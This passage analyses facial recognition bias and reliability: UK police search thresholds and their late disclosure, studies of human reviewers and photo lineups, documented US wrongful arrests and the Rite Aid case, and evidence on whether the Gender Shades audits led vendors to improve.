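Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told the reporters that the episode raised the question of whether facial recognition only becomes useful if its users accept racial and gender biases. The best argument for the lower threshold is that a missed lead may leave a violent offender free, while officers can check and discard a false candidate. That is a reasonable argument for accepting more false candidates than an airport would, but a weaker one for using the lower threshold without knowing how many candidates are correct, especially when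 the people who bear the risk did not choose to be in the gallery and belong disproportionately to certain groups.

### Late disclosure and the defence of manual checks

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's data protection law, also learned of the bias late, about 14 months after police chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, dated 5 December 2025, says that the ICO had heard about the bias only the week before. Emily Keaney, the deputy commissioner, called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

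Earlier Home Office tests, carried out after an update to the search algorithm in 2021, found seven times as many correct matches as before the update, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded to the disclosure in December 2025 by saying that meaningful oversight requires the timely publication of such research.

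The government's main defence is that people check the results. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that humans are involved at every step and that police take no further action until trained officers have reviewed the matches. In *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, published on the government's website, officials say they are confident that training and established practices protect the public from the bias. The National Physical Laboratory says that more than one officer typically reviews the candidates, but its test did not measure the effect of that review.

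Manual checks can greatly reduce the number of innocent people whom the police pursue, but they don't necessarily reduce the inequality. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept 5% of false positives, whatever the person's group. At a threshold of 0.8 in the laboratory's test, 9.9% of searches for absent Black women would then lead to about 0.5% with an accepted error. The rate for white women would fall from 0.1% to 0.005%, and the ratio between the two would still be about 100. To close the gap, reviewers would have to be better at rejecting false matches of Black women than of white women. (How well reviewers do in practice is the subject of the next section.)

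Police forces ran more than half a million searches of the national database between 2018 and 2024. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database as of November 2025, which is some evidence that the checks work. However, nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match.

### The replacement algorithm

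The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia, which had no detectable gap in false positives between Black and white adults in NIST's 2019 searches. In December 2025, the Home Office said that independent testers had found "no statistically significant bias" in the new algorithm, which it expected the police to start using in 2026 after further trials.

Idemia's record is promising, but a small test can miss a real gap, as Cognitec's results show. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's software gave false positives in 1.2% of searches for Black women. These roughly seven searches produced most of the false positives in the whole test. The National Physical Laboratory still judged the differences at that threshold too small to be statistically significant, because seven errors could easily come from one or two people.

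The laboratory defines a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant, so an algorithm would pass more easily in a test with fewer volunteers. It would be more informative to report each group's error rate and margin of error, along with the threshold and gallery size. A difference too small to detect in a gallery of 180,000 could matter in one of 19 million.

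### Live systems

By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST. These systems compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The same formula applies, but with a small gallery and many probes. If cameras scan 50,000 people against a watchlist of 5,000, the system makes 250 million comparisons, about as many as 13 searches of the national database. Almost nobody who passes is on the watchlist, so a live system needs a threshold. Without one, it would raise an alert for every face.

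A false alert affects the passer-by who is mistaken for someone in the gallery. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, is suing the Metropolitan Police after its cameras wrongly identified him. The police didn't arrest him, but he told Wilding and Boffey that officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

The Metropolitan Police collected the photographs of the 401 volunteers in 2022 to test NEC's NeoFace algorithm, and the laboratory later reused them to test Cognitec's. Using the same people makes the two products easier to compare, though not at the same threshold, because each algorithm has its own scoring scale.

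Essex Police stopped using its live facial recognition system after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force had paused the system before the regulator's audit began. In 2024, by contrast, police chiefs returned to the more biased setting for the national database and continued the searches.

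### The inspection and the proposed law

After the laboratory's report, the government asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine how forces search stored images. The inspectorate had previously told forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition and to check images against the national database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). Forces ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024.

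Candelario (2026) summarises the inspectorate's November 2026 findings in *Facial recognition technology*, an article for CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. UK police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied too heavily on a possible match without enough other checks. Forces didn't always record their searches and had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

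These findings weaken the government's defence of manual checks, though they don't show how often the checks fail. The missing records also make the lack of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring, because a mistaken arrest may be impossible to trace to an unrecorded search. Keeping photographs too long puts people at risk of false matches in searches that should not have included them.

The 74% figure is higher than the 56% that forces recorded before they raised the threshold in 2024, and far higher than the 14% they recorded afterwards. This suggests that the stricter threshold is not back in use, but the figures may cover different databases, and a larger gallery or better probes would also produce more possible matches. As in 2024, a high share of searches with possible matches does not show that the searches are accurate.

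The government opened a consultation on police use of facial recognition on the day it published the laboratory's report (Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, APCC, 2025). Eleven months later, on 4 November 2026, it set out its plans for legislation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee police use of current and future technologies. To judge whether a search system is fair, the watchdog would need to know the threshold, which the Home Office and police chiefs have refused to disclose, and how many of the possible matches are the right person.

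## Human review and the documented wrongful arrests

Police forces rely on people to reject the false candidates that a search returns. An association of US police chiefs calls this check "arguably the most important" step in its guidelines, according to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025). In experiments, people make many mistakes when comparing strangers' faces, and they accept a match more readily if they think someone or something else has already accepted it. In the US, more than a dozen documented wrongful arrests have followed false matches that nobody caught in time.

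### How well people check candidates

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested staff of the Australian passport office, who use candidate lists to catch people applying under a second name. Each list showed eight similar faces that an older version of Cognitec's software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. Half the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or say it wasn't there.

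| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check lists as one of many tasks | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the ordinary passport staff, but would never have caught a fraud. Individual staff scored from 20% to 85%, and those with more years in the job did no better.

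The specialists missed the right person about as often as everyone else, but they were less likely to pick a wrong one, the error that endangers an innocent person. The study included only seven specialists, so it can't show whether training made them better or whether people with a talent for faces tend to end up in the job. Talent clearly matters, since "super-recognisers", who are unusually good with faces, scored 76% on the same test, according to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*. An agency could therefore improve its reviews by testing how well staff recognise faces before giving them the work.

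A government audit found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, according to Stewart and Kukucka (2025) in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Untrained users across seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

A strict threshold makes the reviewer's job harder, because only the closest lookalikes get past it. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers good-quality photographs of different people whom commercial algorithms had found similar. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs that would pass only a loose threshold (a false match rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000) and 21% of those that would pass a strict one (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million). At the strict threshold,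 the share of pairs they wrongly accepted varied nearly twofold between algorithms that were about equally accurate on their own.

Strict thresholds are still worthwhile. Going from a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 removes 99% of the false matches. Even if reviewers then accept 21% of the remaining false matches instead of 8.5%, the number of errors that get past both the software and the reviewer falls about 40-fold. A police search of millions of photographs without a threshold returns close lookalikes every time, so reviewers face the harder comparisons without the reduction in false matches.

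Longer candidate lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct picks in an experiment with Australian government face examiners, described in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026).

### How the computer's answer sways people

Edakoth and colleagues didn't tell their volunteers what the algorithm had decided, but a real reviewer usually knows. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured the effect of knowing in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They asked 343 volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some saw a label with each pair that was supposedly the decision of a computer or another person. The researchers assigned these labels regardless of whether the photographs matched.

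| Label on the pair | Different people wrongly accepted as the same | Same person correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The labels made volunteers more likely to say "same" or "different", depending on the label, but no worse at telling faces apart, so overall accuracy barely changed. It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's.

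In this experiment, the labels influenced people both towards and away from accepting a match. In a police search, every face on the list is presented as a possible match, so the influence is always towards accepting. The effect may also be stronger in real cases, where part of the face is often hidden. A later study, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, reports that people relied more on the algorithm's result when a mask covered part of the face, but were just as confident in their own judgement.

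Other information on the screen can have a similar effect. Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 people recruited online a photograph of a real criminal suspect and three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar to the suspect, but they were no more likely to pick it as the culprit. In the other task, the researchers randomly assigned personal details to the candidates. Among the participants who picked someone, 51% picked the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes before, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

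In the first task, 74% of participants picked someone, and in the second, 57% did. All of these picks were wrong. The participants were not police officers, and may have been more willing to guess than someone whose guess could lead to an arrest.

### The other-race effect

People are generally better at recognising faces of their own race. Meta-analyses find this other-race effect reliable but small, according to *The Effects of Handedness Consistency*. *Two Factors in Face Recognition* (Zhou, Burton and Jenkins, 2021) found that familiarity with the person affected recognition several times more than race did. Police reviewers almost always compare strangers' faces, so they get no help from familiarity, and the other-race effect can still add to their errors.

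White and colleagues found no such weakness. Their participants scored 52% when the applicant was non-Caucasian and 48% when the applicant was Caucasian. The researchers suggest this was because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more Caucasian faces to choose from and could find closer lookalikes. The make-up of the gallery may have outweighed any other-race effect.

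Human review would narrow an algorithm's accuracy gap only if reviewers were better at rejecting false matches for the groups that get more of them, and nothing in this research suggests that they are. If most reviewers in a police force are white, the other-race effect would make them slightly worse at rejecting false matches of Black people than of white people.

### Why a lineup is not independent evidence

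US police often follow a search with a photo lineup, in which a witness looks at photographs of the suspect and five "fillers", people known to be innocent. A lineup is useful when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to appearance, such as a fingerprint or a stolen phone. In that case, an innocent suspect would look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and a witness who guessed would pick the suspect one time in six.

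This reasoning fails when the suspect comes from a face recognition search. The software selected that person from thousands or millions because they resembled the culprit, so a witness who remembers the culprit well may pick the suspect for the same reason. The lineup then adds little evidence beyond the search result.

Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students. The students studied photographs of a man until they could sort his pictures from other people's. After a short break, they looked at a lineup containing either another photograph of him or the closest lookalike from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 mugshots.

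| Suspect in the lineup | Students who picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Lookalike from 500 photographs | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 photographs | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 photographs | 20% | 42% | 38% |

Students picked the lookalike about as often as any one of the fillers when the gallery was smallest, and more than twice as often when it was largest.

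By these figures, a lineup pick is weaker evidence when the gallery is larger. A guilty suspect is 6.7 times as likely to be picked as an innocent lookalike from the smallest gallery, but only 2.7 times as likely as one from the largest. If there was a 10% chance before the lineup that the suspect was guilty, a pick would raise it to 43% with the smallest gallery and only 23% with the largest.

The experiment has limits. All the faces were of Black men, the largest gallery supplied only six lookalikes, and studying photographs is different from witnessing a crime. But police galleries hold far more than 24,000 photographs, so their closest lookalikes probably resemble the person being searched for more closely than the experiment's did.

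Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who have used facial recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless other evidence also points to that person. Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup, and argue that such a law might have prevented many of the known cases.

### Robert Williams

The first of these arrests to become widely known followed a theft from a Detroit watch shop in October 2018. A security camera filmed the thief, but the footage was poor and a shadow obscured his face.

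The Michigan State Police searched a still from the video against a database of 49 million photographs. The software returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the ninth-ranked, Robert Williams. Unless the list repeated someone, at least 242 of the candidates were the wrong person. The closest lookalikes among 49 million photographs would normally be harder to reject than any pair in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment.

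Detroit police had no eyewitness to the theft. They showed the video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who then picked Williams from a set of photographs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This was even weaker evidence than an ordinary lineup, because the employee had no memory of the thief and could only compare Williams's photograph with the same poor video that the software and the examiner had used. All three comparisons relied on that video, so they were not independent evidence, although they appeared to be.

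The police didn't check Williams's alibi. In January 2020 they arrested him at home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. "My daughters can't unsee me being handcuffed and put into a police car," he said later. Prosecutors dropped the case, and James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

Williams sued with the help of the ACLU. Under a settlement in June 2024, Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to adopt new rules:

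- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because of a lineup that follows directly from one.
- They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they put someone found by facial recognition in a lineup.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit its cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

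A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The rule on lineups would probably have prevented Williams's arrest, because the only evidence against him was that he resembled a man in a video.

### Other arrests

In February 2023, before the settlement, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a facial recognition search of a surveillance video image returned an old booking photo of her. Police used an old driving licence photo of her in the lineup, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant. The victim had not mentioned a pregnant woman, and the Federation says the video showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. Police held Woodruff for 11 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and she sued but lost.

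Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault on a security guard that he did not commit, and it took him two years to clear his name. The facial recognition search used a grainy picture of a man in a hood with part of his face hidden. Police steered the guard towards picking Gatlin, which they later admitted was improper.

New York's police department had stricter rules than most when it arrested Trevis Williams in 2025. A specialist unit checks image quality and reviews the matches, and a match counts only as a lead, not as grounds for arrest. But the victim then picked Williams from a lineup, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Treating a match as only a lead gives little protection if police can then use a lineup to justify an arrest. Detroit's settlement and Indiana's law prevent police from using lineups this way.

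Angela Lipps, a white grandmother from Tennessee, was accused of bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), her lawsuit says that an investigator in West Fargo ran the photograph from the fraudster's fake ID through facial recognition software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. The photograph on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it, so even a correct match could have led police to the wrong woman. The lawsuit says Lipps differed from the woman on the banks' security video in build, facial features and tattoos.

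TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent nearly six months in jail. Tennessee held her for part of that time over alleged probation violations in an unrelated case, but she then stayed in jail in North Dakota because she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee. By then she had lost her home and car. In September 2026 she filed a $10 million lawsuit against the city of Fargo and the detective who had requested the warrant.

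Police accused Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, in 2023. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but software had matched his photograph to an image of the suspect, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, which gives his first name as Richard. A witness also picked him out of a lineup. After the authorities cleared him, he and the ACLU sued the Jacksonville Beach police and other agencies in June 2026. There were other cases in the area. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes arrests in which police treated a candidate match as grounds for arrest instead of a lead to investigate.

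The most recent court ruling concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids arresting someone solely on an AI system's "uncorroborated conclusion". He also found that the detective, who denies wrongdoing, was not immune from the lawsuit at this stage.

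The ruling helps people whom police arrest on a match alone. It may help less when a witness has picked the same person from a lineup, as in Woodruff's case, because police can present the identification as corroboration. For the ruling to help then, a court would have to accept that the lineup was not independent of the search.

### How many wrongful arrests there have been

The Federation counted "at least nine" documented wrongful arrests in the US as of March 2026, and in June CBS News wrote of "over a dozen". The higher figure doesn't show that police wrongly arrested several more people that spring, because "at least nine" is a minimum and the lists differ in which cases they include. The ACLU's list already had ten cases through 2024, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Adding the 2025 arrests of Trevis Williams and Lipps makes twelve,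 and one more case, such as Osorio's if the ACLU's list doesn't already include it, would bring the total to more than a dozen.

Nobody knows how many people have been wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Police in most of the US don't have to tell defendants that they used it, although Maryland requires them to. Someone whose charges are dropped after a few days may never learn why police suspected them, and if an innocent person accepts a plea bargain, the arrest appears correct in the records. Cases usually become public only when the person finds out about the search and has a lawyer or reporter willing to pursue the case.

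The number of searches is also unknown, so no one can calculate an error rate. *A pragmatic classification framework* compares a few documented cases a year with tens of thousands of searches by federal agencies alone and concludes that these figures are too far apart to support an estimate.

The documented wrongful arrests are too incomplete a record to show whether errors are rare or common. Defenders of the technology can point out that a dozen errors is very few for something police use so often. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with its help in five years. If just 1 in 200 of those arrests was of the wrong person, that would be 14 people, about as many as all the documented cases in the country.

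### Why most known victims are Black

Most of the people in the documented cases are Black. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites an Innocence Project count in which six of seven confirmed misidentifications involved Black people. The cases offer only weak evidence that this pattern is due to the higher false match rates that NIST found for Black people.

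Chance alone is unlikely to explain why six of the seven victims were Black. Black people make up roughly a quarter of those arrested in the US. If they also made up a quarter of the people police searched for, and everyone faced the same risk of wrongful arrest, six or more of seven victims would be Black only about 0.1% of the time.

But police don't use facial recognition evenly across the country. Detroit police arrested three of the early known victims (Robert Williams, Woodruff and Michael Oliver), and more than three-quarters of Detroit's residents are Black. A false candidate usually has the same race and sex as the person in the probe image, so the people police search for largely determine who is at risk. If three-quarters of those people were Black, there would be about a 44% chance that at least six of seven victims were Black, even if the algorithm were equally accurate for everyone.

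Most of the known victims are men, which also suggests that accuracy gaps are not the main cause of the wrongful arrests. False match rates are usually several times higher for women than for men. If women were a quarter of the people searched for and were four times as likely as men to be falsely matched, they would account for 57% of false matches. The racial gap is also less consistent among men, and one of the two algorithms that Wu and colleagues tested made fewer false matches for Black men than for white men.

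How police run their searches helps explain this. Without a score threshold, even an algorithm with equal false match rates across groups would have given Detroit police a list of men who looked like the thief. Accuracy gaps could still matter in such a search if they give false candidates from some groups higher scores, which might make those candidates more convincing to a reviewer. No study has tested this on real police searches, and reports of the arrests seldom include the scores.

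The gallery may matter too, but its effect depends on the kind of photographs it holds. Police arrest Black Americans disproportionately, so a mugshot gallery exposes more of them to false matches and gives the software more Black faces that could closely resemble a Black suspect. In a gallery of driving licences, most of the faces in most states are white, so the closest lookalikes would tend to be white. White and colleagues suspected the same of the Australian passport photographs in their study. The known cases involve both kinds of gallery and pictures from social media.

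The other-race effect could add to the errors of reviewers and witnesses. *Effects of Changes in Background Colour* reports that witnesses in mock-crime studies are more likely to misidentify an innocent person of another race. But accounts of these arrests rarely give the reviewer's or witness's race, so there is no way to tell how often the effect contributed.

Poor investigation is the best-documented cause of the wrongful arrests. Police failed to check an alibi, and made arrests despite a pregnancy in one case and a large difference in height and weight in another. In a separate New York case, a detective got no useful result from a poor image, so he searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, who he thought looked like the suspect. The Washington Post found that officers often arrested the software's top match without investigating first, according to *Police Use of Face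 Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025). Guariglia wrote the article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants to ban police use of the technology.

Police carelessness explains why false matches led to arrests, but it explains the victims' race only if police are more careless when the suspect is Black. The documented cases can't show whether they are, because nobody has collected the cases in which officers checked a false match and rejected it.

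Publicity may also distort the pattern. Civil rights groups and reporters were already looking for racial bias in facial recognition, so they may have been more likely to find and report cases with Black victims. On the other hand, people who can't afford a lawyer are less likely to have their cases discovered, which could hide many Black victims. The more recent Lipps case shows that white people are also at risk, but one case is too little evidence to estimate their share of the victims.

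The most likely explanation for the documented wrongful arrests of Black people is that they make up a large share of the people police search for, and that officers then fail to check the results. Accuracy gaps may have contributed, but no documented case shows that an algorithm equally accurate for all groups would have prevented the arrest. The evidence that false alerts differ between groups is stronger for one pharmacy chain than for the police.

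### Rite Aid

Between 2012 and 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. When the software matched a customer to someone on the company's watchlist, it alerted employees. They followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one store, employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

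Unlike a police search, the system left no time for an investigation between the match and the confrontation. According to the Federation's account of the case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, found that Rite Aid had:

- not tested the software's accuracy, either before or after installing it
- not enforced its standards for image quality, so the watchlist contained poor photographs
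- not taught employees how to interpret an alert, or warned them that it could be wrong
- kept no track of false alerts or of how employees responded to them.

Rite Aid installed its facial recognition system mainly in areas with disproportionately non-white populations, which alone would produce more false alerts there. But the FTC also found a higher rate of false positives in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities, and that difference is not due to the number of stores.

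The higher rate of false alerts is consistent with the gaps that NIST measured, but it does not prove that the algorithm was the cause. The FTC compared stores, not individual customers, and a watchlist with more Black and Asian people on it would also produce more false alerts in those areas. Poor photographs could have added to the false alerts, since a blurred watchlist image can match a similarly blurred image of someone else. The cause made little difference to customers, because employees acted on the alerts either way. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years.

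## Whether outside audits made the systems better

The usual evidence that audits work comes from the response to Gender Shades, a 2018 audit that named Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Within about six months, all three companies had released new software that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. The audit probably contributed to these improvements. But the evidence covers only five companies, including these three, and concerns software that classifies people by sex, so it doesn't show that audits have reduced false matches in face recognition.

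### The re-test of August 2018

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the Gender Shades test on 21 August 2018 with the same portraits of legislators. They added Amazon to the audit because police were using its Rekognition service, and Kairos, a small private company, because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

| Share given the wrong sex | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Everyone, May 2017 | Everyone, August 2018 |
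|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |

All five services still did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men, for whom they made almost no errors. But the gap between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM.

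Raji and Buolamwini partly credit the improvements to how Buolamwini and Gebru released the first audit's results. The release resembled a practice in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to respond, and then publishes. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, without naming any company in it, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the first notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Raji and Buolamwini also think naming several competitors at once helped, because when one fixes its product, the others look worse.

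### Whether being named caused the improvement

The named companies improved a great deal, while Amazon and Kairos still had error rates in August 2018 like those of the named companies a year earlier. This suggests that the audit caused the improvement, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell how fast those two were improving, as Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge. Kairos's error rate for darker-skinned women was 22.5% in 2018. If it had been 42% a year earlier, Kairos would have improved by as many percentage points as Microsoft did.

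Five companies is also a small sample. Even if naming made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the three named companies had the three lowest error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru also picked services partly for their market share rather than at random, and large companies may fix their products faster than small ones whether or not anyone audits them.

The two other companies, Kairos and Amazon, were also an imperfect comparison group. Kairos had followed the Gender Shades findings closely, and the ACLU had publicly embarrassed Amazon a month before the re-test. If either company had already improved its software in response, the comparison understates the effect of audits.

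Accuracy was also rising across the industry. The Federation of American Scientists reports that error rates in face recognition have halved about every two years in some evaluations. At that pace, errors would have fallen by about 35% in the 15 months between the two tests, leaving error rates for darker-skinned women of about 13% at Microsoft and 22% at Face++ and IBM. IBM's actual rate of 17% was not much better, but Microsoft's and Face++'s rates were far better. Gender classification may have improved at a different pace from face recognition, so this comparison is rough.

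IBM's remaining errors also suggest that its update was more a general improvement than a fix for the fault the audit had exposed. Its service misclassified about 94 darker-skinned women in 2017 and 46 in 2018, a drop of about half. Its errors on everyone else fell from about 60 to 10, or by more than four-fifths. Darker-skinned women therefore made up a larger share of IBM's errors after the update.

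IBM's own account also suggests that the audit more likely influenced how the company finished and tested its new model than its decision to build one. In February 2018, Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said the company had been working on the model for eight or nine months, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. The work would then have begun around May or June 2017, half a year before Buolamwini and Gebru sent IBM their results. Puri said the model was not specifically a response to their paper, but that IBM had also set out to address the paper's questions and had used its benchmark. His dates aren't conclusive, because a company has reason to present an improvement as its own idea.

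The evidence is stronger for Microsoft. When it announced the new version, it referred to Gender Shades and described changes aimed at the groups the audit had found were served worst. Microsoft said it had cut error rates by up to 20 times for darker-skinned men and women and by nine times for all women, mainly by using more varied training data. In Raji and Buolamwini's re-test, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell 14-fold, which broadly supports the company's claim. But Gebru worked at Microsoft, so the company may have learned about the problem from her as well as from the publicity.

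Little is known about why Face++ improved. Raji and Buolamwini found almost no public response from the company, but they searched only English-language sources.

Companies might also have tuned their software to the benchmark without improving it on other faces. They had not received the portraits, but could collect them again from the information in the paper, as researchers at IBM did. A later test makes such tuning unlikely for Microsoft. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues ran three services on 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019. Microsoft's service got the sex right in 99.94% of them and Amazon's in 99.75%. The third service, Clarifai's, which no public audit had covered, was 19 percentage points less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

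This repeats the earlier pattern, with small gaps at the audited companies and a large one at the unaudited company. It is weak evidence that audits reduced the gaps, because it adds only one unaudited company and 20 people per group. Amazon's dates don't clearly support that conclusion either. The company says it made major improvements in November 2018, two months before Raji and Buolamwini published their results. The ACLU's test in July might have prompted the update, or Amazon might have already planned it.

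Gender Shades probably led Microsoft to fix its classifier sooner than it otherwise would have, and may have done the same at Face++, but it probably had less effect at IBM. Researchers could measure the effect of audits better by secretly testing many companies' systems, sending the results to a randomly chosen half of the companies, and retesting all the systems on new photographs a year later. They could also publish the names of only some of the companies they notified, to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of learning about the fault.

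### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the results the day after their publication. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood objected first that the test had used face analysis to judge face recognition, although Rekognition offers these as separate features built on different technology and data. The think tank ITIF made the same complaint about press coverage in its *Note to Press* (2019), calling the two tasks "as different as apple trees and apple sauce".

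Amazon was right that the 31% error rate does not apply to police searches. Buolamwini replied that all systems that analyse faces need testing for harmful bias, and that even accurate ones could be used for mass surveillance (Biometric Update, *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*). Her first point is a good reason to test Rekognition's face matching too, but it doesn't answer Wood's objection.

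Wood also complained that the researchers had not said what confidence threshold they used. Gender Shades and the re-test took whichever label, male or female, had the higher confidence. The choice of threshold can greatly affect the result. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the benchmark, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. They traced the difference to IBM counting only answers in which the software was at least 99% confident.

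IBM's figure applies to a customer who discards every less confident answer, and Raji and Buolamwini's to one who uses every answer. A fair report would give both, along with the share of each group's faces that get no answer under the stricter rule. According to eWeek's *IBM Addresses AI Bias with Massive Image Archive*, IBM had cut its error rate for face analysis nearly tenfold. That matches the drop from 34.7% to 3.46%, but the error rate only halved when measured by the audit's original method.

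Wood's third objection was that the researchers had tested an outdated version. The November update came before publication, but the version they tested in August was the one Amazon's customers were using at the time.

Amazon had also tested the newer version itself, on 12,000 photographs of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The test was large enough to reveal a gap like the one in the re-test. But Wood gave no error rates, and he didn't say whether Amazon had looked at Black women separately. If it had combined the sexes, error rates of 30% for Black women and zero for Black men would have averaged 15%. The celebrity test nine months later supports Amazon's claim that the new version was much better, at least on photographs of famous people.

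Amazon tested recognition by comparing photographs of members of parliament with a million other images, and found no false matches at a 99% threshold. This result has the same limits as the company's reply to the ACLU in 2018.

Wood said that Rekognition couldn't be downloaded for testing outside Amazon, and that the company would welcome working with NIST. NIST's study that December did not include Rekognition. The public therefore had to rely on an independent test of a different task and an unpublished test by Amazon.

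A group of AI researchers then defended the re-test in an open letter. They called Amazon's response "disappointing" and asked the company to consider whether police should use its products at all, according to Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* reports that they also warned of automation bias, in which people trust a computer's answer more than it deserves.

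### Routes from an audit to a better product

An audit can reveal a fault that a developer didn't know about. Companies could plausibly have missed such faults in 2017, when they measured accuracy on public datasets with few dark-skinned women. Puri said that IBM's new model used half a million images with a better balance of types, and a different neural network. An audit can inform developers without publicity, and the three companies received the Gender Shades results about seven weeks before the public did. But they must have expected the paper to appear, so it's unclear how much of their response was due to the information and how much to fear of bad press.

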